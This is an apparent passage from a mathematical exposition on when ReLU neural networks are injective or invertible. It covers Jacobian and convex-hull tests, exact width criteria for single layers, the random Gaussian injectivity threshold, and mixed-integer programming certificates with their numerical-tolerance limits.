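These results use the network's behaviour at infinity, so they do not apply to a bounded region. We can build a counterexample from the map E. We divide a square containing (0, 0) and (0, 2π) into small triangles that are not too thin, with both points as corners, then keep the values of E at the corners and interpolate linearly inside each triangle. If the triangles are small enough, the Jacobian on each is close to that of E, so every determinant is positive and the interpolated map is one-to-one near every point. But it still sends (0, 0) and (0, 2π) to the same point. Absolute values can express any continuous piecewise-linear map, so a ReLU network can compute this one on the square.

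A Jacobian determinant of constant sign can be enough if the network is also one-to-one on the region's boundary. In *On Definable Open Continuous Mappings*, Đinh and Pham (2021) study a class of maps that includes every ReLU network. They prove that an open map from one closed ball to another, sending boundary to boundary and interior to interior, is one-to-one on the whole ball if it is one-to-one on the boundary. A coherently oriented network satisfies the openness condition, so in this setting it is enough to check that no two boundary points have the same output. However, a network maps most balls to sets that are not balls, which limits the direct use of the theorem.

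### A test for convex regions

A stronger condition on the Jacobians avoids any reference to the boundary. Let p and q be two inputs in a convex region, so that the segment between them stays inside it. Suppose that a fraction tᵢ of the segment lies in the piece with Jacobian Jᵢ. On that part of the segment, the output changes by tᵢJᵢ(q − p). Adding up the changes gives

f(q) − f(p) = M(q − p), where M = t₁J₁ + t₂J₂ + … .

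The fractions are non-negative and sum to 1, so M is a weighted average of Jacobians. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the Jacobians. If every matrix in the hull is nonsingular, then M(q − p) is nonzero whenever p and q differ, so the network is injective on the region.

*On the Inverse Function Theorem* (Clarke, 1976) introduced the local form of this test. The generalised Jacobian at a point is the convex hull of all limits of Jacobians at nearby points. For a ReLU network, these limits are the matrices of the pieces that touch the point. If the generalised Jacobian contains no singular matrix, the function is one-to-one near the point. The test must cover the whole convex hull because nonsingular pieces can have a singular average, as with |x| at 0, where the slopes −1 and 1 average to 0.

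Clarke gives the example f(x, y) = (|x| + y, 2x + |y|). Its Jacobian has rows (s, 1) and (2, t), where s and t are the signs of x and y. In the convex hull of these four matrices, s and t can take any values from −1 to 1, so the determinant, st − 2, always lies between −3 and −1. Clarke applies his theorem near the origin, but f has the same four Jacobians across the whole plane, so it is injective everywhere.

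The test also limits how much an output error can grow when someone recovers the input. Fukui, Kurdyka and Paunescu (2007), in *Tame nonsmooth inverse mapping theorems*, prove that

|f(q) − f(p)| ≥ δ|q − p|,

where δ > 0 is the distance from the convex hull to the nearest singular matrix. The inverse Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1/δ. In Clarke's example δ is about 0.38, so recovering the input magnifies an output error by a factor of at most about 2.62. Fukui and colleagues prove the bound for networks with more outputs than inputs too, in which case a matrix counts as singular if its null space contains a nonzero vector.

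G fails the test on any ball around the origin, because the hull contains both J and −J, and their average is the zero matrix. But a one-to-one network can also fail the test. G is one-to-one on the open upper half-plane, yet the average of the first and last Jacobians in its table is singular, with rows (0, −1) and (0, 0). The map E is also one-to-one on horizontal strips of height up to 2π, but it passes the test only on strips of height up to π.

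Checking every matrix in a convex hull can be difficult, but a simpler condition requires only one check per piece. The symmetric part of J, (J + Jᵀ)/2, is positive definite if vᵀJv > 0 for every nonzero vector v. If this holds for every piece that meets the region, it also holds for every weighted average M. Then Mv is nonzero for every nonzero v, so the network is injective on the region. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of these symmetric parts, the inverse Lipschitz constant is at most 1/λ.

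A network of the form x + g(x) passes this test if g changes by at most L times the change in its input, for some L < 1, because the smallest eigenvalue is then at least 1 − L. Other networks may pass only after an invertible linear change of their outputs, which does not affect injectivity. Clarke's example fails because s can be −1. Swapping its two outputs changes the rows to (2, t) and (s, 1), which makes the symmetric part positive definite for all s and t between −1 and 1.

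For a box-shaped region, such as the set of greyscale images, a weaker condition is enough. Olech, Parthasarathy and Ravindran (1990) recall Gale and Nikaido's theorem that a smooth map is injective on a box if all principal minors of its Jacobian are positive throughout the box. A principal minor is the determinant of a submatrix formed from rows and columns with the same numbers. A ReLU network is also injective on the box if the matrix of every piece in the box satisfies this condition. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −3) and (0, 1) satisfies it, although its symmetric part is not positive definite.

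Checking only the minors from the upper-left corner is not enough. Fukui and colleagues recount that the economist Paul Samuelson asked whether it was, and Gale and Nikaido found a counterexample. An n × n matrix has 2ⁿ − 1 principal minors, so computing them one by one is practical only for networks with few inputs.

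## When does a single ReLU layer lose information, and how wide must it be to lose none?

The determinant tests apply only to networks with as many outputs as inputs. A single ReLU layer often has more neurons than inputs, but its simple structure allows exact criteria of another kind. We write the layer as ReLU(Wx + b), with n inputs and m neurons. Neuron i has a weight vector wᵢ, which is row i of W, and a bias bᵢ. Its preactivation, wᵢ·x + bᵢ, is the input to its ReLU.

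### The inputs behind one output

Suppose we know an output y and want every input x that produces it. Each active neuron gives an equation, wᵢ·x + bᵢ = yᵢ, while each inactive neuron gives only an inequality, wᵢ·x + bᵢ ≤ 0. The preimage of y is the set of inputs that satisfy all these conditions, and it is convex.

If the weight vectors of the active neurons span the input space, the equations have only one solution. Otherwise there is a space N of directions orthogonal to all of those vectors, and moving along N changes no active neuron's output. Only the inequalities can then limit the preimage. Behrmann and colleagues describe this with a property they call omnidirectionality. A group of inactive neurons is omnidirectional on N if every nonzero direction v in N satisfies wᵢ·v > 0 for at least one neuron in the group. Their theorem gives three possible shapes for the preimage:

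- **A single point**, if the equations have one solution, or if the inactive neurons with preactivation exactly 0 at that point are omnidirectional on N by themselves.
- **A bounded polytope with more than one point**, if the inactive neurons are omnidirectional on N, but the preimage is not a single point.
- **An unbounded set**, if the inactive neurons are not omnidirectional on N.

If x is in the preimage and some nonzero v in N has wᵢ·v ≤ 0 for every inactive neuron i, then x + tv has the same output for every t ≥ 0, so the preimage contains a ray. If no such v exists, moving far enough from x in any nonzero direction in N activates an inactive neuron and changes the output. The preimage then contains no ray, and because it is closed and convex, it is bounded. Only inactive neurons with preactivation exactly 0 can block an arbitrarily small step in N, because a negative preactivation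 stays negative if the step is small enough.

The inequalities rarely fix the input to a single point. If N has dimension k, omnidirectionality requires at least k + 1 neurons, so at least k + 1 hyperplanes would have to meet at one point in a k-dimensional space. Behrmann and colleagues conclude that in practice a preimage is a single point only when the active weight vectors span the input space.

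Three unit vectors in the plane, 120 degrees apart, show all of these cases. Let

w₁ = (0, 1), w₂ = (−√3/2, −1/2), w₃ = (√3/2, −1/2),

with all biases zero. For the output (1, 0, 0), the first neuron gives x₂ = 1. The other two then require x₁ ≥ −1/√3 and x₁ ≤ 1/√3, so the preimage is a horizontal segment of length 2/√3, or about 1.15. Without the third neuron, the upper limit on x₁ disappears and the segment becomes a ray.

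| Output of the three neurons | Preimage | Preimage after removing the third neuron |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | the point (√3, 1) | the ray x₂ = 1, x₁ ≥ −1/√3 |
| (1, 0, 0) | the segment x₂ = 1, −1/√3 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1/√3 | the same ray |
| (0, 0, 0) | the origin | a 60-degree wedge |

The last row contains the rare exception. No neuron is active at the origin, but all three preactivations are exactly 0 there and the three vectors are omnidirectional in the plane, so the inequalities alone determine the input uniquely.

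Behrmann and colleagues applied the theorem to the first hidden layer of their MNIST classifier. They made the layer 3,500 neurons wide so that roughly 784 neurons, one per pixel, would likely be active for a given image. They took the preimage to be a single point when at least 784 neurons were active, and otherwise used a linear program to test whether it was bounded. Between 723 and 784 active neurons, the preimages of some test images were bounded and others were unbounded. With fewer than 723 active neurons, the preimages were unbounded.

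These results describe preimages in the whole 784-dimensional space. Pixel brightness lies between 0 and 1, so the valid images in a preimage always form a bounded set. Recognition depends on whether that set contains visibly different images. In initial experiments, Behrmann and colleagues found bounded preimages only where the equations already fixed the image so closely that any remaining changes were imperceptible.

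### A condition for all inputs at once

A layer is injective on the whole input space if different inputs always give different outputs. Puthawala and colleagues prove that a ReLU layer without biases is injective on the whole space exactly when, for every input x, the weight vectors wᵢ with wᵢ·x ≥ 0 span the input space. When these vectors span the space for a given x, the weight matrix W has a directed spanning set with respect to x.

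Haider and colleagues extend the condition to layers with biases and to limited regions. The condition at x is now that the weight vectors of the neurons with wᵢ·x + bᵢ ≥ 0 span the input space. If it holds at every point of a convex region, the layer is injective there. To prove this, suppose that x and y in the region have the same output, and let z be their midpoint. If a neuron's preactivation at z is non-negative, so is the average of its preactivations at x and y, since the two are equal. If either of these preactivations is positive, the other must equal it, because the outputs agree. If neither is positive, both must be 0 for their average to be non-negative. Either way, wᵢ·(x − y) = 0. The weight vectors of such neurons span the input space by the condition at z, so x = y.

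Conversely, suppose the spanning condition fails at some x in an open region. Then some nonzero v is orthogonal to the weight vectors of all neurons with non-negative preactivations at x. For small t, moving from x to x + tv leaves those preactivations unchanged and keeps the others negative, so the layer has the same output at both points.

A single ReLU layer without a further linear layer is easier to analyse than a whole network because, if it is one-to-one near every point of an open convex region, it is one-to-one on the whole region. A network can be one-to-one near every point of such a region and still map two of its points to the same output, as the interpolated exponential map does. The layer's invertibility radius at an input is the distance to the nearest point where the spanning condition fails.

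On a region that is neither open nor convex, a layer can satisfy the spanning condition and still have collisions. In the three-neuron example, the inputs (1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, √3/2) both give the output (√3/2, 0, 0). At each input, one preactivation is positive and another is exactly 0, so the condition holds. An input cannot collide with another if its active weight vectors, those with strictly positive preactivations, span the input space, because their outputs then determine the input. For a finite collection of images, it is therefore enough to check that each image's active weight vectors span the input space.

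A ReLU layer with biases is injective on the whole space if it remains injective after deleting the neurons with negative biases and setting the other biases to zero. Puthawala and colleagues also state the converse, but it is false. For example, the neurons ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − x) together determine x, since the first minus the second is x − 1. Deleting the first neuron, which has a negative bias, and setting the second's bias to zero leaves only ReLU(−x), which is not injective.

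### Why the minimum width is 2n

A ReLU layer with as many neurons as input dimensions is never injective on the whole space. If its weight matrix W is singular, adding a nonzero null vector of W to an input leaves the output unchanged. If W is invertible, some input x satisfies Wx + b = (−1, …, −1), where b is the bias. Every neuron is inactive at x and at all nearby inputs, so the layer maps all of these inputs to zero.

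Haider and colleagues prove that an injective layer needs at least 2n neurons, whatever its biases. Some direction u is not orthogonal to any weight vector. Far enough along u, the biases no longer matter, and the active neurons are exactly those with wᵢ·u > 0. Far enough along −u, the active neurons are exactly the others. For the layer to be injective, the weight vectors in each group must span the n-dimensional input space, so each group has at least n neurons.

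A layer with the minimum width of 2n neurons can preserve all information about its input x. One such layer has zero biases and uses the rows of any invertible n × n matrix B, along with their negatives, as weight vectors. For each coordinate t of Bx, the layer outputs ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t), whose difference is t, so the output determines Bx and therefore x. The negated rows can also be scaled by positive factors, because dividing ReLU(−dt) by d > 0 gives ReLU(−t). Adding more neurons to the layer cannot make it lose information.

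Puthawala and colleagues prove that, apart from the order of the rows, every injective layer of 2n neurons without biases has this form. Opposite inputs activate complementary groups of neurons, and each group needs at least n, so exactly n neurons are active on every linear piece. When the input crosses the border wᵢ·x = 0, neuron i switches on or off, and another neuron must switch the other way at the same border to keep n active. Its weight vector must therefore be a negative multiple of wᵢ.

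They tried this structure in DCGAN, a network that generates images from random codes. In several layers that doubled the dimension but were not injective, they replaced the filters with pairs of the form C and −s²C. On two face datasets, the modified network's images were comparable in quality to the original's, and a second network trained to infer the codes did better than it had with the original.

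### Choosing biases for a ball

On a bounded region, biases can keep enough neurons active for a narrower layer to be injective. Suppose the weight vectors have length 1 and the region is a ball of radius r around the origin. Then wᵢ·x ≥ −r on the ball, so biases of at least r keep every preactivation non-negative. The layer is then affine on the ball and injective whenever W has rank n, even if W is square. But the ReLU has no effect there, so it is more useful to ask how small the biases can be while keeping the layer injective.

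The three vectors at 120 degrees need a common bias of at least 1/2, the value in the earlier example, to lose no information on the unit disc. At the input x = w₁, the other two weight vectors have inner product −1/2 with x, so with any smaller bias only one neuron is active there. Four vectors pointing to the corners of a regular tetrahedron need a common bias of 1/√3, or about 0.58, on the unit ball in three dimensions.

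For less regular weight vectors, Haider, Ehler and Balazs (2023), in *Convex Geometry of ReLU-Layers, Injectivity on the Ball and Local Reconstruction*, give a method that they call polytope bias estimation. For the unit ball, it works as follows:

1. Scale every weight vector to length 1, dividing its bias by the same factor, and form the convex hull of the weight vectors. The method requires the origin to lie strictly inside this polytope.
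2. List the facets, which are the polytope's (n − 1)-dimensional faces. The weight vectors at the corners of any one facet span the input space.
3. Draw the cone from the origin through each facet. Together the cones cover the whole space, so every input in the ball lies in at least one of them.
4. For each neuron i, look at the cones of all facets that have wᵢ as a corner. Find the smallest value of wᵢ·x for inputs x in those cones and in the ball, and require bᵢ to be at least minus that value.

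For every input in the ball, the neurons at the corners of its facet then have non-negative preactivations, so the spanning condition holds. Because the ball is convex, the layer is injective on it. For a ball of radius r, the required biases are r times those for the unit ball.

If wᵢ has a non-negative inner product with every weight vector that shares a facet with it, the smallest value in step 4 is 0 and a zero bias is enough. The 12 corners of a regular icosahedron meet this condition. They form six opposite pairs, so a layer with these weight vectors and zero bias is injective on the whole space.

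The method's condition is sufficient for injectivity but not necessary. A large facet can force large biases even when the neurons of a neighbouring facet would have been enough, so a layer that fails the test may still be injective. Listing the facets also becomes impractical when there are many inputs.

Haider and colleagues used the method to follow small classifiers during training on the Iris data, which has four measurements per flower. The networks had one hidden layer of 10, 20, 60 or 100 neurons, and the scaled data lay in a ball of radius 3.1. The share of biases that met the sufficient condition rose as training went on, most strongly in the narrower layers. This suggests that training partly made up for the lack of width. It does not show that the trained layers were injective, because the method guarantees injectivity only when every bias it uses meets its bound.

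### Random Gaussian weights

Networks usually start training with random weights, and a random layer is unlikely to contain pairs of exactly opposite weight vectors. Xie (2026), in *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer*, proves a sharp width threshold for layers with n inputs, m outputs, zero biases and weights drawn independently from a normal distribution. As n grows with the ratio m/n held fixed, the probability that the layer is injective on the whole space tends to 0 if the ratio is below the threshold and to 1 if it is above. The threshold is at least 4 and less than 7, and numerical evaluation puts it near 6.698. The proof does not cover the case where the ratio equals the threshold.

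For Gaussian weights, any n of the weight vectors are linearly independent with probability one, so the spanning condition holds, and the layer is injective, exactly when every nonzero input activates at least n neurons. Inputs with some preactivations exactly 0 need no separate treatment, because some small change to the input makes all of those preactivations negative and leaves the other signs unchanged, so the number of active neurons stays the same.

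An input chosen without looking at the weights activates each neuron with probability 1/2, so a layer slightly wider than 2n usually activates enough neurons to recover that input. But the layer is injective only if every input can be recovered, including one chosen after seeing the weights to activate as few neurons as possible. Puthawala and colleagues demonstrated the difference on MNIST digits with a layer of 2.1n neurons, which earlier work had suggested was wide enough to invert a layer around a fixed input. They scaled the weight vectors to length 1, averaged them and reversed the sign. With high probability, this input activates fewer than n neurons. When they blended digits with it, some of the mixtures also activated too few neurons to be recovered.

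A simple argument gives a lower bound on the threshold. By a theorem of Cover, if we take slightly fewer than 2n of the neurons, then with high probability some direction makes all of them inactive. That leaves about m − 2n neurons, and at least n of them must be active, so m must be at least about 3n even if they all are. This is the first bound in *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues, 2023). The direction was chosen without regard to the remaining neurons, however, so only about half of them are active. Xie uses this to improve the bound to 4n, since (m − 2n)/2 must be at least n.

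To find the threshold, let e(α) be the smallest number of neurons active in any direction, divided by n, in the limit of large n with m/n = α. The layer changes from non-injective to injective where e(α) = 1. Xie proves that e is convex and never decreases, and that e(0) = 0, so it equals 1 at only one ratio. At a ratio of 6.698, an input chosen in advance activates about 3.35n neurons, but the worst direction activates only about n.

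Maillard and colleagues had recognised the calculation of e(α) as a known problem in statistical physics, the spherical perceptron. The direction u plays the part of a physical state, and the number H(u) of active neurons plays the part of its energy. Physicists replace the lowest energy with the soft minimum

−(1/β) log(average of e^(−βH(u)) over all directions u),

which approaches the true minimum as β increases. Maillard and colleagues evaluated its limit with the replica method, a technique from physics that is not a rigorous proof, and predicted a threshold between 6.6979 and 6.6982. They also proved that layers with a ratio above about 7.65 are injective with probability tending to 1. This refuted a prediction of 8.34 that others had obtained from a topological quantity, the average Euler characteristic.

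Xie proves the formula behind the prediction of 6.698, but not the numerical value itself. The formula accounts for correlations between input directions, arranged in a hierarchy with any number of levels. Any finite hierarchy gives an upper bound on the threshold. Xie's numerical searches gave 7.648 for the simplest case, 6.716 with one more level, 6.700 with two and 6.698 with sixteen. Exact arithmetic certifies only that the threshold is below 7.

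These results concern the limit of many inputs. Haider and colleagues used sampling to test layers with 2 to 30 inputs, and also saw a transition near 6.7 when the biases were zero. This support is limited, because they chose their correction for insufficient sampling empirically. Random biases blurred the transition, and larger biases blurred it more.

### From one layer to a network

If every layer is injective, so is the whole network, because the output determines the last hidden values, those determine the values before them, and so on back to the input. But a layer that is injective on its whole domain needs at least twice as many neurons as the layer before it, so ten such layers would multiply the width by at least 1,024.

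As the one-input network f showed, a later layer needs to be injective only on the values it can receive. In an example by Puthawala and colleagues, an injective layer ReLU(Wx) feeds a second ReLU layer whose weight matrix is the identity. The second layer is square, so it is not injective on its whole domain, but it leaves the non-negative numbers it receives unchanged.

A network can also narrow again after a wide layer without losing information. Puthawala and colleagues prove that multiplying the output of an injective network by a random matrix with at least 2n + 1 rows preserves injectivity with probability one. The network's possible outputs form finitely many flat pieces of dimension at most n, so the differences between points on any two pieces lie in a linear subspace of dimension at most 2n + 1. A random matrix with 2n + 1 rows is one-to-one on each of these subspaces with probability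 one, so it sends no two different outputs to the same point. Alternating wide injective layers with such matrices keeps the width from growing exponentially.

Similar savings are possible in deep networks with random weights. Maillard and colleagues note that applying their single-layer bound to each of L layers requires a final width of about 7.65ᴸ times n. Paleka and Clum had used the structure of each layer's outputs to show that a width of n(C₁ + C₂ L log L) is enough, for some constants C₁ and C₂. *Globally injective and bijective neural operators* (Furuya, Puthawala and colleagues, 2023) shows that networks whose inputs and outputs are functions can also be injective as a whole when their last layer is not.

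The Gaussian threshold does not determine whether a trained layer is injective, because training changes the biases and makes the weights depend on one another. The first hidden layer of Behrmann and colleagues' classifier had 3,500 neurons for 784 input pixels, or about 4.5 per pixel. With Gaussian weights and no biases, about 1,750 neurons would be active for a typical image, more than enough to recover every pixel. In the trained layer, the number of active neurons was often close to 784, and for some images it was too low to determine the image.

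Extra width alone does not guarantee that a ReLU layer keeps all the information in its input. If all the weight vectors have a negative inner product with some direction, every neuron is inactive far enough along that direction. A trained layer of 2n neurons whose weight vectors come in opposite pairs loses no information, although random layers of that width almost always lose some.

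## How can a trained network be proved invertible on a given ball?

The Jacobian tests can reject invertible networks, and the exact criterion for a single ReLU layer does not cover a whole network. Cui and colleagues give a method that is exact, at least in principle, for ReLU networks of any depth. It exhaustively searches a ball for two different inputs with the same output, so finding no such pair proves that the network is injective on the ball.

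### The collision with the greatest distance

Let f be a continuous function and B a closed, bounded set of inputs, such as a ball together with its boundary. Define

p* = max ‖x − y‖ subject to x, y in B and f(x) = f(y).

Then f is injective on B exactly when p* = 0. Pairs with x = y always satisfy the constraints, so p* is at least 0. If f is injective on B, no other pairs satisfy them, so p* = 0. Otherwise, some pair with x ≠ y satisfies them, so p* > 0. Continuity is needed only to make the set of allowed pairs closed, so that the maximum exists.

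A more direct search would require x ≠ y, but optimisation software accepts only conditions of the form ≤, ≥ or =. Maximising the distance between x and y makes that condition unnecessary, because the search can start from x = y and move the two inputs apart.

For a chosen input c, we can also fix y = c and compute

P* = max ‖x − c‖ subject to x in B and f(x) = f(c).

By the same argument, P* = 0 exactly when no other input in B has the output f(c).

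These two problems correspond to the two distances from a chosen input c introduced earlier. The invertibility radius r is the largest radius such that f is injective on every smaller ball around c. The pseudo-invertibility radius R is the distance from c to the nearest other input with the same output. A ball of radius R around c contains both c and that other input, so f is not injective on it, and therefore r ≤ R. The gap can be large. For example, at the turning point 0 of the one-input network f(x) = −ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1), r is 0 but R is 2, because the only other input with output 0 is 2.

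For c = 0.4, the nearer turning point of the same network is 0, so r = 0.4. The inputs −0.4 and 1.6 also produce the output f(0.4) = −0.4, so R = 0.8.

| Radius | Interval | p* | Colliding pair furthest apart | P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | [0, 0.8] | 0 | none | 0 |
| 0.41 | [−0.01, 0.81] | 0.02 | −0.01 and 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.5 | [−0.1, 0.9] | 0.2 | −0.1 and 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | [−0.4, 1.2] | 0.8 | −0.4 and 0.4 | 0.8 |
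| 1 | [−0.6, 1.4] | 2 | −0.6 and 1.4 | 0.8 |

### Encoding one ReLU

Cui and colleagues compute p* for a ReLU network by writing the problem as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear or quadratic constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here those variables are binary (0 or 1), and most indicate whether a neuron is active.

Suppose a neuron has preactivation z and output a = ReLU(z), and that l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in the ball, with l ≤ 0 ≤ u. A binary variable t and four linear constraints describe the neuron exactly:

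a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ z − l(1 − t), a ≤ ut.

If t = 1, the second and third constraints give a = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. If t = 0, the first and fourth give a = 0, and the second requires z ≤ 0. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) used this encoding to check whether small changes to an image could alter its classification.

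The bounds l and u must be valid, because if u is smaller than a value that z can reach, the program leaves out part of the ball and may miss a collision. Cui and colleagues compute the bounds by interval arithmetic. To bound a preactivation from above, they use the upper end of each incoming range where the weight is positive and the lower end where it is negative. They then apply ReLU to the resulting range and continue to the next layer.

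When l ≥ 0 the neuron is active throughout the ball, and when u ≤ 0 it is inactive throughout, so neither case needs a binary variable. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and solve a linear program for a tighter bound only if the neuron's state is still undecided. In the one-input example with c = 0.4 and radius 0.5, the preactivation x − 1 lies between −1.1 and −0.1, so the third neuron is always inactive. At radius 0.4 all three states are fixed, so the network is a single affine map with slope −1 on the interval and no search is needed.

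### The full program

For a network with n₀ inputs and n hidden neurons, and a ball of radius ρ in the maximum norm, the program has four parts:

1. **Two inputs.** Every coordinate of x and y must lie within ρ of the corresponding coordinate of c.
2. **Two copies of the network.** Both copies have the same weights and biases. The copy that receives x has binary variables t, and the copy that receives y has its own binary variables s.
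3. **Equal outputs.** The last weight matrix must give the same result for the final hidden values of both copies. The last bias cancels.
4. **The distance.** A variable w must equal the largest absolute difference |xᵢ − yᵢ|, and the program maximises w.

The second copy needs its own binary variables because colliding inputs can lie on different linear pieces. At radius 0.5 in the example, x = −0.1 activates the first neuron and y = 0.1 activates the second. If both copies shared the variables t, the program would compare only inputs on the same piece, so it would find collapses but miss folds. Cui and colleagues' printed program declares both t and s but uses t in the constraints for both copies. This appears to be a misprint, since their count of binary variables includes both sets.

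In the fourth part, the constraints w ≥ xᵢ − yᵢ and w ≥ yᵢ − xᵢ keep w from being too small. As the program maximises w, it also needs an upper limit. Cui and colleagues add binary variables Fᵢ and F′ᵢ for each coordinate, require exactly one of all these 2n₀ variables to be 1, and impose

w ≤ xᵢ − yᵢ + 4ρ(1 − Fᵢ) and w ≤ yᵢ − xᵢ + 4ρ(1 − F′ᵢ).

If Fⱼ = 1, then w = xⱼ − yⱼ, and the lower limits ensure no other coordinate differs by more. The upper limits for the other coordinates have no effect, because w is at most 2ρ and every difference is at least −2ρ.

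The distance takes 2n₀ binary variables and the two copies take 2n, for a total of 2(n₀ + n). The example needs eight, or six at radius 0.5, where the third neuron needs none. The variables F′ᵢ are unnecessary, because swapping x and y turns a solution with F′ⱼ = 1 into one with Fⱼ = 1. To compute P*, we can replace the second copy with the known output f(c), which removes another n variables.

If the ball is Euclidean, its constraints are quadratic. We can still measure the distance between x and y in the maximum norm, because if p* is zero in one norm, it is zero in every norm.

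Cui and colleagues also extend the method to residual networks, which add the input x to the output of the other layers. They carry x through the hidden layers as two non-negative parts, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), which later ReLUs leave unchanged. At the end, they subtract the second part from the first to recover x. This turns the residual network into an ordinary ReLU network with 2n₀ extra neurons in each hidden layer. The extra neurons are not essential. Tjeng and colleagues note that shortcut connections are already linear, so the program can add x and y directly to their respective outputs before setting the outputs equal.

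### How the solver rules out every collision

Solvers for these programs use branch and bound. They first allow each binary variable to take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves a linear program that is much easier to solve. Its maximum is at least p*. The solver then picks a variable with a fractional value and splits the problem in two, setting the variable to 0 in one part and 1 in the other. It discards a part if the constraints contradict each other or if the upper bound is no higher than the value of the best pair already found. To prove injectivity, the solver must bring the upper bound down to 0 in every part.

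Tight bounds on the preactivations shorten this search. With a fractional t, the constraints allow a neuron's output to be as large as u(z − l)/(u − l). For the first neuron of the example at radius 0.5, l = −0.9 and u = 0.1, so the constraints allow an output of up to 0.09 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. The number of parts can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons that are neither always active nor always inactive.

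A standard way to check properties that involve several inputs is to use a copy of the network for each input. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use two copies to check that similar inputs always give similar outputs. They save time by bounding the difference between each neuron's values in the two copies, but their method may fail to prove a property that holds.

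### Finding the largest radius

A larger ball contains every pair of inputs in a smaller one, so p* never decreases as the radius grows. Cui and colleagues can therefore find r by bisection. Around c = 0.4, a search between 0 and 1 starts at radius 0.5, where there is a collision. There is none at 0.25 or 0.375, but there is one at 0.4375, so r lies between 0.375 and 0.4375. Each test halves the remaining range, so 20 tests determine r to within about a millionth. The lower end of the final range is the radius to report, since the network is injective on the ball of that radius.

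Because the search compares outputs, it also finds collisions not caused by folds or collapses, such as those of the map G, which winds twice around the origin. G is injective strictly to the right of the line x = 0, and every square centered at (0.5, 0.2) with radius less than 0.5 lies in that region. At radius 0.5, the square includes both (0, 0.3) and (0, −0.3), which have the same output, so p* jumps from 0 to 0.6.

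Cui and colleagues demonstrated the method on a randomly generated network with one input, two hidden layers of ten neurons and one output. Computing r for this network takes at most 42 binary variables.

| Input c | r | Interval on which the network is injective | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.8 | 0.157 | −1.957 to −1.643 | not reported |
| −1 | 0.322 | −1.322 to −0.678 | 0.553 |
| −0.3 | 0.214 | −0.514 to −0.086 | not reported |

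When a network has one input variable, a turning point always lies between two colliding inputs, so at least one end of each interval must be a turning point. The two radii at −1, r and R, have different practical meanings. Suppose we know that an input lies within 0.5 of −1. If its output is f(−1), the input must be −1, because 0.5 is less than R. But some other outputs come from two or more inputs in that range, because 0.5 is greater than r.

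This experiment checks the method on a case simple enough to plot, but it used random weights, so it provides little evidence about trained networks. Cui and colleagues also applied the method to a trained network with two state variables that models a chemical oscillator. For that network, the square for r just touched the set of turning points, and the square for R reached the nearest extra preimage.

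### Why solver tolerance matters near the true radius

Cui and colleagues used Gurobi, a commercial solver that works in floating-point arithmetic. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, by default it accepts a constraint violated by up to 10⁻⁶ and treats a variable as an integer if it is within 10⁻⁵ of one.

The condition f(x) = f(y) therefore becomes |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ 10⁻⁶. In the example, f has slope −1 on the interval [0, 0.8], so at radius 0.4 the solver may return two inputs 10⁻⁶ apart, although f is injective there. On a piece with slope 0.001, the two inputs could be 0.001 apart. So the user has to choose a small threshold and treat any smaller p* as zero.

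Just above the true radius r = 0.4, the threshold can cause the test to miss real collisions. At radius 0.41, p* is 0.02, which is easy to distinguish from numerical error, but at radius 0.40001 it is only 0.00002. With a threshold of 10⁻⁴, the network passes at every radius up to about 0.40005.

A threshold can also miss some folds however large the ball is. The function −ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − δ), with δ > 0, is the example scaled by δ. It has turning points at 0 and δ, and its colliding inputs are at most 2δ apart. If δ = 10⁻⁵, a threshold of 10⁻⁴ misses all of these collisions. So even if the solver makes no other errors, the result proves only that inputs further apart than the threshold have different outputs.

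Computing R is less delicate because P* is either 0 or at least R, so the solver does not have to distinguish a very small positive distance from 0 unless R itself is tiny.

The tolerance on binary variables can also produce false collisions. If u = 1,000 and the solver accepts t = 0.00001 as zero, the constraint a ≤ ut lets an inactive neuron output 0.01. Tighter bounds reduce this error. To confirm a reported collision, we can fix all the binary variables at 0 or 1 and solve the remaining linear program in exact arithmetic.

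A report that no collision exists is harder to check. Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* states that the company cannot provide a mathematical proof that a solution to a mixed-integer program is truly optimal. A certificate of invertibility requires such a proof, because p* = 0 means that no better pair exists. A radius computed this way is therefore strong numerical evidence but not a strict proof.

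A newer solver could provide the missing proof. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon et al., 2025) describes a mode that solves mixed-integer linear programs with rational data exactly, without tolerances. This mode can also save the steps of its proof to a file for independent proof checkers. It applies to the program for the maximum norm because computers store a trained network's weights with finitely many digits, which makes them rational numbers. The bounds on the preactivations must also be exact or rounded outwards.

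An exact proof of invertibility applies to the network as a mathematical function, not necessarily to its floating-point implementation. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) notes that results from exact solvers hold only if the network runs in exact arithmetic. For example, ReLU(x + 1) is injective on [0, 1], but in double-precision arithmetic the inputs 0 and 10⁻²⁰ both give the output 1.

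### What the certificate covers

A certificate for a ball proves that no two distinct inputs in it have exactly the same output, but very different inputs can still have almost the same output. For example, the function 0.001x is injective everywhere, so r is infinite, but inputs 10 apart have outputs 0.01 apart. Rounding the output to one decimal place makes the inputs 0 and 10 indistinguishable.

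Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, asks whether all inputs in a set A whose outputs lie in a set B are within a distance δ of each other. This question also covers near-collisions. If B is a small box around an observed output, the answer is yes when the output determines the input, among those in A, to within δ. Wurm shows that two copies of the network are again enough, with both outputs required to lie in B. To cover all outputs at once, we can replace f(x) = f(y) in the original program with the requirement that no output coordinate differs by more than ε. The maximum is then the greatest distance between two inputs in the ball whose outputs are that close.

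The certificate also doesn't cover inputs outside the ball, which can share outputs with inputs inside it. So someone can use it to infer the input from the output only if they already know the input lies in the ball.

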